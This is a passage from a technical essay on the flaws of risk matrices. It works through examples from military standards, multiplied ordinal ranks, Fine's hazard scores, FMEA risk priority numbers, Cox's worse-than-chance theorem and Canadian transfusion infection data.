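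Guzie proposed a matrix with five levels on each axis, divided at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and five risk classes with the same limits. Guzie designed it mainly for attacks on military systems, where severity can be the probability that a hit disables the target, but recommended it for hazards of every kind. It puts S and L in the same class. If severity is the loss as a share of $200 million, the risk is 0.2 × 0.00075 = 0.00015 for S and 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005 for L. Both are far below 0.1 and therefore "Very Low", as any accident with a probability under 0.1 would be.

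More recently, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, by two serving officers (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), argued that assessors overlook some hazards because nobody can quantify them. This criticism concerns the matrix's inputs, and addressing it would not change the order of S and L.

The Air Force has added a calculation that does bear on the order. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017) tells programmes to estimate "expected future losses" in three steps:

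1. Choose a period of exposure, such as a test programme or a year of operations.
2. Multiply the flying hours in that period by the accident rate per hour. (If the rate changes over time, the programme has to integrate it over the period instead.)
3. Multiply the expected number of accidents by the cost of each, in lives, aircraft or money.

The bulletin gives an example of why the rating alone is not enough. A hazard that destroys the aircraft has a probability of one in 100,000 per flying hour. The risk is rated HIGH both for a test programme of 100 hours, which has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an aircraft, and for a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year, which would lose one a year on average.

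The same calculation would show that L costs more than S. The 2020 bulletin keeps this calculation, under the name "projected losses", but requires the full written assessment only for Serious and High risks. For Medium and Low risks, the US Air Force requires a programme to document only the hazard and the reasons for its risk level. With 10,000 flying hours per aircraft, S and L are both Medium, so the programme need not document which of them costs more.

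## A leaking car and a leaking aircraft: multiplying and adding ranks

Each cell of the sample matrices in MIL-STD-882C contains a priority. Many organisations instead calculate the priority by giving each category on the two scales an ordinal rank and multiplying the two ranks. For example, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix B* contains a five-by-five matrix with scores from 1 (rare, with very low impact) to 25 (almost certain, with very high impact).

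Krisper uses two oil leaks to show how such a score can go wrong. A car leaks half a litre every week, and an aircraft leaks 100 litres every half-year. The scales are:

| Rank | Impact (litres per leak) | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.1 | Yearly |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | Monthly |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Weekly |
| 4 | Over 10 | Daily |

- Car: impact 2 × frequency 3 = 6. The loss is 0.5 × 52 = 26 litres a year.
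- Aircraft: impact 4 × frequency 1 = 4. The loss is 100 × 2 = 200 litres a year.

The car gets the higher score, although the aircraft loses 7.7 times as much oil. Krisper puts the car's loss at about 100 litres a year, half the aircraft's, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the inversion is worse than the original example suggests. It runs in the same direction as the inversion between the depot's collisions and fire.

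The frequency scale has no category for twice a year. Yearly is the closer match, since twice a year is double the yearly rate but only a sixth of the monthly one. A cautious assessor might still round up to monthly, which changes the result. Adding the ranks instead of multiplying them also changes it.

| Aircraft's frequency rating | Product (car scores 6) | Sum (car scores 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly (1) | 4, inversion | 5, tie |
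| Monthly (2) | 8, correct order | 6, correct order |

Rounding up does not fix every case. If an aircraft leaked 100 litres exactly once a year, its frequency would need no rounding, yet it would still score 4 against the car's 6 while losing almost four times as much oil.

### Why the product favours the car

Each step up a scale raises the rank by one but multiplies the real quantity by a factor that the rank does not show. On the impact scale, each limit is 10 times the previous one. On the frequency scale, going from yearly to monthly multiplies the frequency by 12, from monthly to weekly by about 4.3, and from weekly to daily by 7.

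The aircraft's leak is 200 times as large as the car's, but its impact rank is only twice as high. The car leaks 26 times as often, and its frequency rank is three times as high. Multiplying the ranks therefore gives more weight to the car's higher frequency than to the aircraft's larger leak, even though the leaks differ more in size than in frequency.

Multiplication also favours hazards in the middle of both scales. Among pairs of ranks with the same sum, the product is highest when the ranks are equal, so in the Civil Aviation Authority's matrix 3 × 3 scores 9, 2 × 4 scores 8 and 1 × 5 scores 5. If every step on both scales meant a factor of ten, these three cells would cover the same range of expected losses. A rare event with very high impact (1 × 5) scores less than an unlikely one with medium impact (2 × 3 = 6), although the rare event's expected loss would typically be ten times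 as large, and almost 1,000 times if the two events lay at opposite extremes of their cells.

In *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, Braband (2016) sets two requirements for such a score: similar risks should get the same score, and risks with the same score should be similar. Using numerical values typical of those in standards, Braband finds that multiplying ranks meets neither requirement. Two scenarios with the same product can differ in risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

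The draft of IEC 62443-3-2, a security standard for industrial control systems, used the product to calculate the level of protection that a system needed. The formula divided the score by 4, which was considered tolerable, subtracted a quarter, rounded down and capped the result at 4. A score of 3 × 3 therefore required level 2, while 2 × 4 and 1 × 5 required only level 1. The draft failed its vote. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, attributes the failure mainly to theoretical deficiencies and a poor fit with the rest of the standard, and asks why anyone should multiply the ranks instead of adding them.

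### When adding ranks is sound

Addition works if the ranks behave as logarithms, because logarithms turn a product into a sum:

log(frequency × loss) = log(frequency) + log(loss)

A rank behaves as a logarithm when every step multiplies the real quantity by the same factor. If that factor is ten on both scales, each extra point in the sum stands for ten times the expected loss. Ranking hazards by the sum then gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss, apart from the effects of rounding into categories. This rounding can reverse the order of two hazards, but only if their expected losses differ by less than a factor of ten. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, designs a whole matrix on logarithmic scales, which is discussed in the case of redesigned matrices.

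A sum has the further advantage that the starting number does not matter. If the frequency and impact scales both began at 0, every sum would fall by two and the order would stay the same. In a product, the aircraft's frequency rank of 0 would give it a score of 0, however much oil it leaked. (Numbering both scales from the most serious category down, so that a low product means a high priority, would put the aircraft first. The case of drilling risks examines that effect.)

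Krisper's scales meet the condition only roughly, which is why the two leaks tie. The car ranks two steps higher in frequency and the aircraft two steps higher in impact, so their ranks add up to the same total. But the aircraft's leak is 200 times as large, while the car's is only 26 times as frequent, so the aircraft's risk is about 7.7 times the car's.

A matrix from the International Maritime Organization shows why the spacing of the ranks matters. It adds a severity index from 1 to 4 to a frequency index from 1 to 7, and the UK Ministry of Defence, which reprints it, explains that the sums can be read as logarithms of risk. Only the odd frequency numbers have names: extremely remote (1), remote (3), reasonably probable (5) and frequent (7). A frequent, minor hazard scores 7 + 1 = 8, and a remote, catastrophic one scores 3 + 4 = 7. Renumbering the four named frequencies from 1 to 4 would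 change these scores to 5 and 6, reversing the order.

Ratings can be disputed even when the ranks are evenly spaced. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability. A sum of 7 gives the lowest safety class, A, and a sum of 10 gives the highest, D. Engineers may rate exposure by either how often a driving situation occurs or its share of operating time, and Krisper points out that switching between the two can change the score. A change of one rank can move a product from class D to class C, which by Krisper's account halves the development effort.

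### The US Army's weighted score

*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a matrix from a 2009 guide by the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command. The matrix ranks likelihood from 1 to 5, with a weight of 0.4, and consequence from 1 to 4, with a weight of 0.6.

| | Negligible | Marginal | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 2.6, yellow | 3.2, orange | 3.8, red | 4.4, red |
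| Highly likely | 2.2, green | 2.8, yellow | 3.4, orange | 4.0, red |
| Likely | 1.8, green | 2.4, yellow | 3.0, orange | 3.6, orange |
| Unlikely | 1.4, green | 2.0, green | 2.6, yellow | 3.2, orange |
| Almost never | 1.0, green | 1.6, green | 2.2, green | 2.8, yellow |

Wall's formula multiplies the two weighted ranks, but the printed scores are weighted sums. An almost certain, marginal hazard has a printed score of 3.2, which is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2, while the product would be 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.4. If the weighted ranks were multiplied, the weights would not affect the order of the scores, because they would multiply every score by 0.24.

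When the ranks are added, these weights make one step in consequence count as much as one and a half steps in likelihood. For that to be correct, the steps in consequence would have to be larger by a matching amount. For example, if each step in likelihood multiplied the probability by 10, each step in consequence would have to multiply the loss by about 32 (10 to the power of 1.5). Wall notes that the weights come without justification.

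Likelihood categories are also hard to space equally when the top ones are close to certainty. In one set of limits Wall uses as an illustration, "highly likely" means a probability of 0.90 to 0.95 and "almost certain" means at least 0.99. Moving from the first to the second adds 0.4 to the score but raises the expected loss by at most 11 percent. At the other end of the scale, "almost never" covers all probabilities from 0 to 0.10.

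In the same set of limits, a negligible loss is below 5 units of cost, a marginal one is from 5 to 20, and a catastrophic one is 40 or more. The following pair is then in the wrong order, by colour as well as by score:

- Almost certain, marginal: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The score is 3.2 (orange).
- Almost never, catastrophic: 0.10 × 200 = 20. The score is 2.8 (yellow).

A larger weight for consequence would correct this pair, but the matrix also makes the opposite error:

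- Almost never, catastrophic: 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. The score is 2.8 (yellow).
- Almost certain, negligible: 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. The score is 2.6 (yellow).

Here the hazard with the lower score has 79 times the expected loss. No choice of weights can put both pairs in the right order. The pair with the marginal loss requires a consequence weight more than twice the likelihood weight, and the pair with the negligible loss requires one less than 1.33 times as large. (Wall's main complaint is that the scores ignore the decision maker's preferences, a subject for the case of earthquake damage.)

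### Fine's risk score

Some scoring systems don't use consecutive ranks. In *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards*, a US Naval Ordnance Laboratory report, Fine (1971) multiplies three ratings whose values rise in uneven steps. Two of them are exposure, which is how often the event that could start an accident occurs, and probability, which is the chance that the accident then follows.

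| Consequences | Exposure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100: damage over $1 million | 10: many times a day | 10: the expected result |
| 50: $500,000 to $1 million | 6: about once a day | 6: an even chance |
| 25: $100,000 to $500,000 | 3: weekly to monthly | 3: an unusual coincidence |
| 15: $1,000 to $100,000 | 2: monthly to yearly | 1: a remote possibility |
| 5: up to $1,000 | 1: rarely | 0.5: extremely remote |
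| 1: minor damage | 0.5: not known to have occurred | 0.1: "one in a million" |

If the ratings were proportional to the real quantities, their product would be proportional to expected loss and the order would always be correct. They rise far more slowly than that, and inversions are possible. In this invented pair, the accident follows every time, so both hazards have a probability rating of 10:

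- $200 of damage every day: 5 × 6 × 10 = 300. The expected loss is $73,000 a year.
- $400,000 of damage every four years: 25 × 1 × 10 = 250. The expected loss is $100,000 a year.

Slowly rising ratings would not change the order of risks if they shrank every quantity in the same way. For example, multiplying the square roots of frequency and loss gives the same order as multiplying frequency and loss themselves. In this pair, Fine's tables reduce a factor of 2,000 in loss to 5 and a factor of about 1,460 in frequency to 6, a small mismatch that produces a small inversion.

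Fine's list ranks collisions between pedestrians and hand carts at a blind corner (score 60) above a propane tank explosion that would kill someone and cause $200,000 of damage (score 37.5). That order may well be right, since Fine considered one of the two ways the tank could explode almost a one-in-a-million possibility. But the list does not include the accident rates needed to check the order.

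To decide whether a remedy was worth its cost, Fine divided the score by ratings for that cost and for how much of the hazard would remain, and considered the expense justified if the result was above 10. An $85 mirror at the blind corner scored 15. Moving the propane tank for $16,000 scored 4.7, so Fine recommended cheaper protection such as a steel barrier. This use requires more of the ratings than ranking does, because the result depends on how many times worse one hazard is than another. The laboratory reported saving many thousands of dollars by using the formulas to cancel projects that the risks did not justify. Those were true savings only if the scores were roughly proportional to the risks.

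### Risk priority numbers

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method common in the car industry and elsewhere, uses a similar score. Engineers list the ways in which a part or process can fail and rank each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch in time). They multiply the three ranks to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

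Krisper objects to the detection rank because a hazard is no less severe when someone can detect it. This is true, but the expected loss does fall if inspectors catch the fault before it does any harm, so a detection factor is reasonable in principle. However, its ranks are not proportional to the chance of missing a fault, just as the other ranks are not proportional to frequency and loss.

*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes several consequences of multiplying the ranks. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and some of them, such as 60 and 120, come from 24 different combinations of ranks. Raising the occurrence rank from 4 to 5 may represent a doubling of the failure rate, but it raises the risk priority number by only a quarter. In an example from Innovation.world, an engineering reference site, a failure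 with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 2 scores 40, and so does one with severity 4, occurrence 5 and detection 2.

Braband (2004), in *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept*, calls the existing number seriously flawed and proposes an improved one, the sum of the three ranks. The 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for the method, includes this sum as an alternative for cases where the ranks can be put on a logarithmic scale. Ciani and colleagues say the sum closes the gaps between values, but object that it has only 28 possible values, one of which comes from 75 different combinations. This objection is weak if the ranks are logarithmic, because combinations with the same sum then have roughly the same risk and should tie.

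Having more distinct values does not make a score more accurate. Ciani and colleagues also describe a formula that raises 3 to the power of each rank and adds the results, which gives 220 distinct values. A failure ranked 10 for severity and 1 for both occurrence and detection scores 59,055, while a failure ranked 9 on all three scales scores 59,049. The formula therefore ranks the almost impossible, easily detected failure as the greater risk. Ciani and colleagues conclude that no alternative fixes every fault and that the classical number is still suitable in many cases.

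Another remedy is to replace the product with tables that assign an action priority to each combination of ranks, as a handbook by the American and German car-industry bodies AIAG and VDA does. Whoever writes such a table can give a failure of severity 10 whatever priority they think it deserves. But the table is in effect a risk matrix with a third axis, so failures in different cells can still be in the wrong order.

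Some analysts still multiply but limit what they infer from the result. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking proton therapy for cancer patients. Experts scored 44 possible failures, first without any check and then with each method. The sum of the risk priority numbers fell by 40.3 percent with checks of the machine's log files, 34.7 percent with physical measurements and 8.5 percent with a second dose calculation.

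Emert and colleagues accept that multiplying ordinal ranks is not formally valid. They use the totals to compare methods within one workflow, and advise against drawing conclusions from the order of individual failures. This avoids some of the worst uses of the number, such as setting a fixed threshold for acceptable risk. But the percentages still depend on the numbers assigned to the categories, and the gap of less than six points between log files and measurements might not hold under a different numbering.

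Emert and colleagues suggest that their framework could also work with additive scores. That would need an extra step, because adding the logarithms for several failures does not give their combined risk. If each point represents a tenfold increase, two failures that each score 5 together have about twice the expected loss of one, but their summed score of 10 represents 100,000 times the loss of one. An analyst would have to convert each score back into an expected loss before adding them.

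## Cox's two-by-two matrix: rankings worse than chance

The fuel and oil leaks are single pairs of hazards, and a defender of the risk matrix could dismiss them as unlucky choices. Cox's 2008 article makes a more general claim. Under some conditions, a matrix ranks hazards so badly that a manager would do better to toss a coin. The article brings four charges:

- Matrices have poor resolution. They give the same rating to very different risks, and can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, "e.g., less than 10%".
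- They make errors, by rating the smaller of two risks higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can be "worse than useless".
- They misallocate resources, because the categories are not enough to decide how to divide money among safeguards. (The case of earthquake damage returns to this charge.)
- Their inputs and outputs are ambiguous. Two users can give opposite ratings to the same pair of risks, as they could with the weekly fuel leak.

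### The 10 percent figure

The figure of 10 percent counts only the pairs whose order the ratings guarantee. The other 90 percent include ties, and pairs whose ratings differ but whose possible expected losses overlap. The matrix still puts many of these overlapping pairs in the right order.

The ratings in a two-by-two matrix can determine which of two hazards is riskier for only a few pairs. Severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A hazard in the upper half of both scales is rated high, one in the lower half of both is rated low, and one in the upper half of only one scale is rated medium. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post that explains Cox's article, assumes that the two values are independent and evenly spread. A quarter of hazards are then rated high, a quarter low and half medium.

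A high hazard has an expected loss of at least 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and a low one has less than that, so the matrix always ranks these two classes correctly against each other. A medium hazard can have any expected loss from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps both of the other classes. The ratings therefore guarantee the right order only for pairs with one high and one low hazard, which make up 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 12.5 percent of all pairs.

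Another 37.5 percent of pairs are ties, and the remaining half pair a medium hazard with a high or low one. Integrating over the cells shows that the matrix misorders 17.3 percent of the medium-low pairs and 2 percent of the medium-high ones. Over all pairs, it orders 57.7 percent correctly, ties 37.5 percent and misorders 4.8 percent. Counting all ties and all pairs with one medium hazard as errors would give an error rate of 87.5 percent, about 18 times too high.

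The share of settled pairs varies widely between matrices. If hazards are spread evenly over the 24 cells of the Def Stan table, with the power-of-ten bands assumed earlier, the classes settle 37.5 percent of pairs, because classes two or more steps apart never overlap. In the authority matrix of MIL-STD-882C, with the money limits of the 2000 edition, the classes settle no pairs, because HIGH starts at an expected loss of $1, LOW reaches $1,000, and MEDIUM overlaps both. Ten percent is therefore a plausible figure for a poor matrix, but it does not apply to every matrix.

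### Hazards on a falling line

The 4.8 percent error rate depends on frequency and severity being independent. Cox's central example instead makes frequency fall as severity rises:

frequency = z − severity

Here z is a fixed number between 0.5 and 1, and severity runs from 0 to z. Writing s for severity, the expected loss is

s × (z − s) = z²/4 − (s − z/2)²

The expected loss is therefore greatest when severity is z/2, which makes frequency z/2 as well. It falls as severity moves away from that point in either direction. The rest of the argument takes four steps:

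1. A low hazard has a severity below 0.5 and a frequency below 0.5. Its severity must therefore lie between z − 0.5 and 0.5, a range centred on z/2.
2. A high hazard would need at least 0.5 on both scales, and so a total of at least 1. Since z is less than 1, there are none.
3. All other hazards are medium. Their severities lie outside the central range, so every medium hazard is farther from z/2 than every low one.
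4. Every medium hazard therefore has a smaller expected loss than every low hazard.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) restate the example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* and report that most medium points have smaller risks than any low point. For z between 0.5 and 1, all medium points do.

The table below uses z = 0.75.

| Severity | Frequency | Expected loss | Rating |
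|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.1406 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

If a severity of 1 means a $1 million loss and frequency is the yearly chance of an accident, the last row is a $700,000 accident with a 5 percent chance. It is rated medium and costs $35,000 a year on average. A $450,000 accident with a 30 percent chance is rated low, though it costs $135,000 a year on average.

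Hazards rated low have severities between 0.25 and 0.5 and expected losses from 0.125 to 0.1406. Those rated medium have expected losses of 0.125 or less. If severity is spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, a third of the hazards are rated low and two thirds medium. A random pair contains one of each with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The matrix ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order and gives both hazards the same rating in the other 5/9, so it ranks no pair correctly.

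A manager who used this matrix and tossed a coin only to break ties would be right in 5/18 of pairs, or 28 percent, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin every time. The ratings do carry information, because a manager who reversed them and put the hazards rated low first would be right in 72 percent of pairs.

Hazards rated low have, on average, almost twice the expected loss of those rated medium (0.135 against 0.073). Many organisations use a matrix for initial screening and do not examine hazards rated low any further. Here, that would exclude a third of the hazards, which account for 48 percent of the total expected loss.

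This two-by-two matrix meets Cox's condition of weak consistency, which compares only the top class with the bottom one. The condition does not prevent worse-than-chance rankings here because no hazards fall in the top class.

### Why severe hazards are often rarer

The example matters more when severe hazards tend to be infrequent. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, of the situations where people use a matrix, because risk management has already made the most serious accidents less frequent. The 1993 military standard's stricter rules for catastrophic and critical hazards also tend to make those hazards less frequent.

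The way people compile a list of hazards can also make frequency and severity negatively correlated on the list, even if the two were independent among all the hazards that ever existed. An organisation can't tolerate a hazard that is both frequent and disastrous for long, and few people bother to record one that is both rare and trivial. The hazards that remain tend to be frequent and mild, rare and severe, or somewhere in between.

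According to Rozell's *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, the least likely events in terrorism assessments commonly have the largest impact. But Rozell considers the uncertainty so great that analysts are unlikely to know the correlation between likelihood and impact. Without knowing it, they could not tell whether their matrix was helping or misleading them.

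Krisper also notes that statistical tests can detect correlated factors in numerical estimates, but that this is hard with categories alone. Krisper suggests trying to avoid correlated factors, but this advice suits a scoring system with a dozen inputs better than a risk matrix. Expected loss needs both frequency and severity, so an assessor cannot drop one because it is correlated with the other.

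When frequency and severity rise together, a matrix avoids these errors. If frequency always equals severity, for example, a hazard that is higher on one scale is also higher on the other, so whenever the matrix rates two hazards differently, it ranks them correctly. The two-by-two matrix then orders half of all pairs correctly and ties the rest. However, the matrix is unnecessary in this case, because severity alone would give the same ranking. Krisper notes that two scales that always show the same value contain no more information than one.

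### Scatter and other lines

Real hazards would not fall on a single line, as they do in Cox's example. One way to add scatter is to let the sum of frequency and severity range from 0.5 to 1 and spread the hazards evenly over that strip. A third of the hazards are still low and two thirds medium, and frequency and severity are still strongly negatively correlated (−0.82). But the average expected loss is now the same in both classes, and the matrix is right about as often as it is wrong.

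The table below compares this case with the others. Its last column shows how often the manager would be right after tossing a coin to break ties, so anything below 50 percent is worse than chance.

| Spread of hazards in the two-by-two matrix | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right after breaking ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency equals severity | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Independent values | 57.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
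| Sum spread from 0.5 to 1 | 21.6% | 55.6% | 22.8% | 49.4% |
| Sum exactly 0.75 | 0% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| Sum exactly 1.25 | 44.4% | 55.6% | 0% | 72.2% |

With this much scatter, the matrix's rankings are almost exactly as accurate as random ones. A narrower strip around 0.75 would bring back more of the ranking errors.

The last row has a perfect negative correlation but no errors. Frequency and severity add up to 1.25 and neither can exceed 1, so severity runs from 0.25 to 1. The line still slopes downwards, but it now passes above the corner where the four cells meet instead of below it, so no hazard is rated low. The hazards in the middle of the line, which have the largest expected losses, exceed 0.5 on both scales and are rated high. Those at the ends are rated medium.

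Eight to Late writes that a random ranking is better than the matrix's if the correlation is negative, which is too strong. Cox claims in the abstract only that a matrix "can be" worse than useless for such risks, and the last row shows why the weaker wording is correct. On these scales, though, a line below the corner is the more realistic of the two. A sum of 1.25 would require every hazard to have at least a quarter of both the maximum severity and the maximum frequency, and few organisations could survive such a set of hazards.

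The number of errors also depends on z. It is highest at z = 2/3, where the matrix rates half of the hazards low and half medium, and so gets half of all pairs wrong. As z approaches 0.5 or 1, nearly all hazards fall into one class, and most pairs become ties.

### More cells

A two-by-two matrix is much coarser than anything in MIL-STD-882, and adding cells improves the rankings. Suppose each scale has four equal bands, numbered 1 to 4, and each cell's score is the product of its two numbers. On the line z = 0.75, the hazards at either end score 3 and those in the middle score 4. This matrix ranks 4/9 of pairs correctly, ties 5/9 and ranks none wrongly, the reverse of the two-by-two result.

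This happens partly because the line passes through the corners of the new cells. At z = 0.875 it doesn't, and the scores jump up and down along the line.

| Severity | Frequency | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0 to 0.094 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.094 to 0.156 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.156 to 0.188 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
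| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.188 to 0.191 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The other half of the line mirrors the first three rows. The hazards with the largest expected losses score 4, the same as those with the smallest. With severity spread evenly along the line, this matrix is right in 20 of 49 pairs, tied in 17 and wrong in 12. The two-by-two matrix is also wrong in 12 of 49 but right in none, so the finer matrix turns many ties into correct comparisons without making fewer errors.

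In the Def Stan table, bands that rise by powers of ten also limit the damage by confining errors to neighbouring classes, whatever the correlation between frequency and severity. There can still be many such errors if a site's hazards lie on the wrong sides of the borders, as the depot's collisions and fire do. Cox's proof therefore shows that the ratings alone cannot rule out a worse-than-chance ranking, but it does not show how often one occurs. That depends on where the real hazards lie, which is why Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on infections from blood transfusion.

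### The 2005 paper on rating systems

*Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems* (Cox, Babayev and Huber, 2005) had already described reversed rankings. It examined schemes that rate the risks of antimicrobial drugs used in animals by combining labels such as high, medium and low. The paper found that systems meeting conditions practitioners had proposed as reasonable can reverse rankings. They can also give uninformative ratings, for example by often attaching the most severe label to tiny risks.

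Rozell retells an example from the paper about two imaginary biological weapons. Each has a value from 1 to 6 for accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Values of 1 and 2 are low, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 and 6 high.

- Agent A has the values 3, 3 and 6, which makes it medium, medium and high.
- Agent B has the values 4, 4 and 4, which makes it medium on all three.

Judged by the labels, A is the greater threat. If risk is the sum of the three values, the agents tie at 12. If it is the product, B is greater, at 64 against 54. (Rozell gives A's product as 36, but 3 × 3 × 6 is 54. The order is reversed either way.)

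The reversal requires only some variation within a category, not correlation. A's two medium values are at the bottom of the medium band and B's are at the top, but the labels don't show this. Rozell adds that the problem disappears if each label stands for one value, although such a scale no longer groups anything. The 2008 article also described conditions in which these reversals are usual rather than occasional.

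Ratings are valuable to a decision maker only if they could improve a decision. In their 2005 paper, Cox and colleagues conclude that a rating system can have zero value when most risks are small and a few are large, because the ratings may fail to pick out the large ones. The authority matrix of MIL-STD-882C comes close to this when it rates an accident with an expected loss of $4 as HIGH. If enough such hazards share the label with a few very costly ones, a manager who reads only the labels might as well choose among these hazards at random.

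### Replies and extensions

Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, accepts all four criticisms, but only "within an academic framework evaluating poorly designed matrices without consideration of the inputs". His point about design has some merit, since a four-by-four matrix does much better on Cox's line. His point about inputs is weaker, because in the proof the matrix ranks the risks in the wrong order even though every input is exact and every rating is correct. A manager who checked the underlying numbers would find the error, but would no longer be relying on the matrix.

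Glen Alleman, commenting on Eight to Late's post, objected that multiplying probability and impact is invalid because they are distributions, not single numbers. The blogger agreed that they are distributions, but replied that Cox's results apply wherever people define risk by a formula such as probability times impact. The reply holds for expected loss, which uses the average loss per event, a single number. The objection still matters for the severity rating, because an assessor has to choose one outcome from many.

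Evidence for the charge of ambiguity comes from Ball and Watt's *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (*Risk Analysis*, 2013), which examined how reliably matrices rank hazards in public leisure activities. The European Food Safety Authority's *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* cites it as showing that different people produced vastly different evaluations. Ball and Watt concluded that matrices may give an "artificial and even untrustworthy picture" of which hazards matter most. Ambiguity is a separate problem from the falling line and could worsen or reduce the misordering there, since a mistaken rating sometimes corrects a misordered pair by accident.

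Not everyone who cites Cox's criticism takes it into account. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* cites Cox when describing the matrix as simple and practical, then explains that traditional matrices multiply probability by impact. In 2015, Vatanpour and colleagues also found little sign in the public health literature that anyone had acted on the warning.

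In their 2026 report on proton therapy, Emert and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying ranks creates a bias towards the middle of both scales, which is a problem for hazards that are severe but rare, or frequent but mild. On Cox's line, the two-by-two matrix has the opposite bias, underrating the hazards in the middle and overrating those at the ends. An organisation that replaced such a matrix with multiplied ranks could therefore exchange one bias for the other.

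Weather forecasters have encountered a different kind of reversal. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) compare two forecasts under a scheme that issues no warning for any category with a probability below 10 percent.

- Forecast A gives a 9 percent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather. No category reaches 10 percent, so there is no warning.
- Forecast B gives an 11 percent chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. It leads to a yellow warning.

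Forecast A is plainly more threatening, with a 27 percent chance of at least moderate weather and some chance of extreme weather. The matrix doesn't show this because it splits one threat across three columns, much as an assessor can split a hazard into several smaller entries. Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, instead define the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster rates the probability of each, and the highest resulting warning level applies. Forecast A would then have a 27 percent chance of "moderate or worse" weather and lead to a warning.

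Their framework guarantees only that the warning level never falls when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe, and does not try to rank hazards by expected loss. This condition is weaker than the one Cox tested, and even the two-by-two matrix meets it. On Cox's line, however, any hazard that is more severe than another is also less frequent, so the guarantee does not determine how any two hazards are ordered.

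## Infections from blood transfusion in Canada: a test on real data

Cox used hypothetical hazards on a falling line to show that a matrix can rank hazards worse than chance. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the same effect in real hazards. They needed a set with known frequencies in which the severe hazards were likely to be rare. Drinking water was a candidate because health authorities increasingly use matrices for it, but little can be learned about illness from water monitoring data, and outbreaks are rare in affluent countries. Blood transfusion was more suitable because, after contaminated blood had infected patients with HIV and hepatitis C, researchers made a concerted effort to estimate how often donations carried a wide range of infections.

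### The twelve hazards

The frequencies come from Canadian public health reports covering 1987 to 1996. Vatanpour and colleagues sorted them into categories adapted from Britain's National Health Service. The five severity categories run from an injury that needs little or no treatment to death or irreversible harm. The six frequency categories start at one in a million and rise by powers of ten.

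To calculate expected losses, they gave each severity category a single value, from 10 for the mildest to 100,000 for the worst, again in powers of ten. The results have no unit, so they are useful only for comparing infections.

| Infection | Severity | Frequency | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Cytomegalovirus | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| TT virus | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
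| SEN virus | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| HIV | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Hepatitis G | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Syphilis | 10,000 | 0.000006 | 0.06 |
| Hepatitis B | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| HTLV (a virus that can cause leukaemia) | 10,000 | 0.0000008 | 0.008 |
| Hepatitis C | 1,000 | 0.000004 | 0.004 |
| Bacterial contamination | 100 | 0.000026 | 0.003 |

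The rank correlation between frequency and severity is −0.81, so the severe infections are indeed mostly the rare ones. (HIV and hepatitis G have the same expected loss, although HIV is far more dangerous to the person infected. Whether they should count as equal is a question for the case of earthquake damage.)

### No inversion among the real infections

The matrix has four classes: low, medium, high and very high. None of the infections fell in the top two, probably because blood services had focused on reducing the most extreme risks. The study therefore cannot show how well the matrix ranks the hazards that managers would most want to find.

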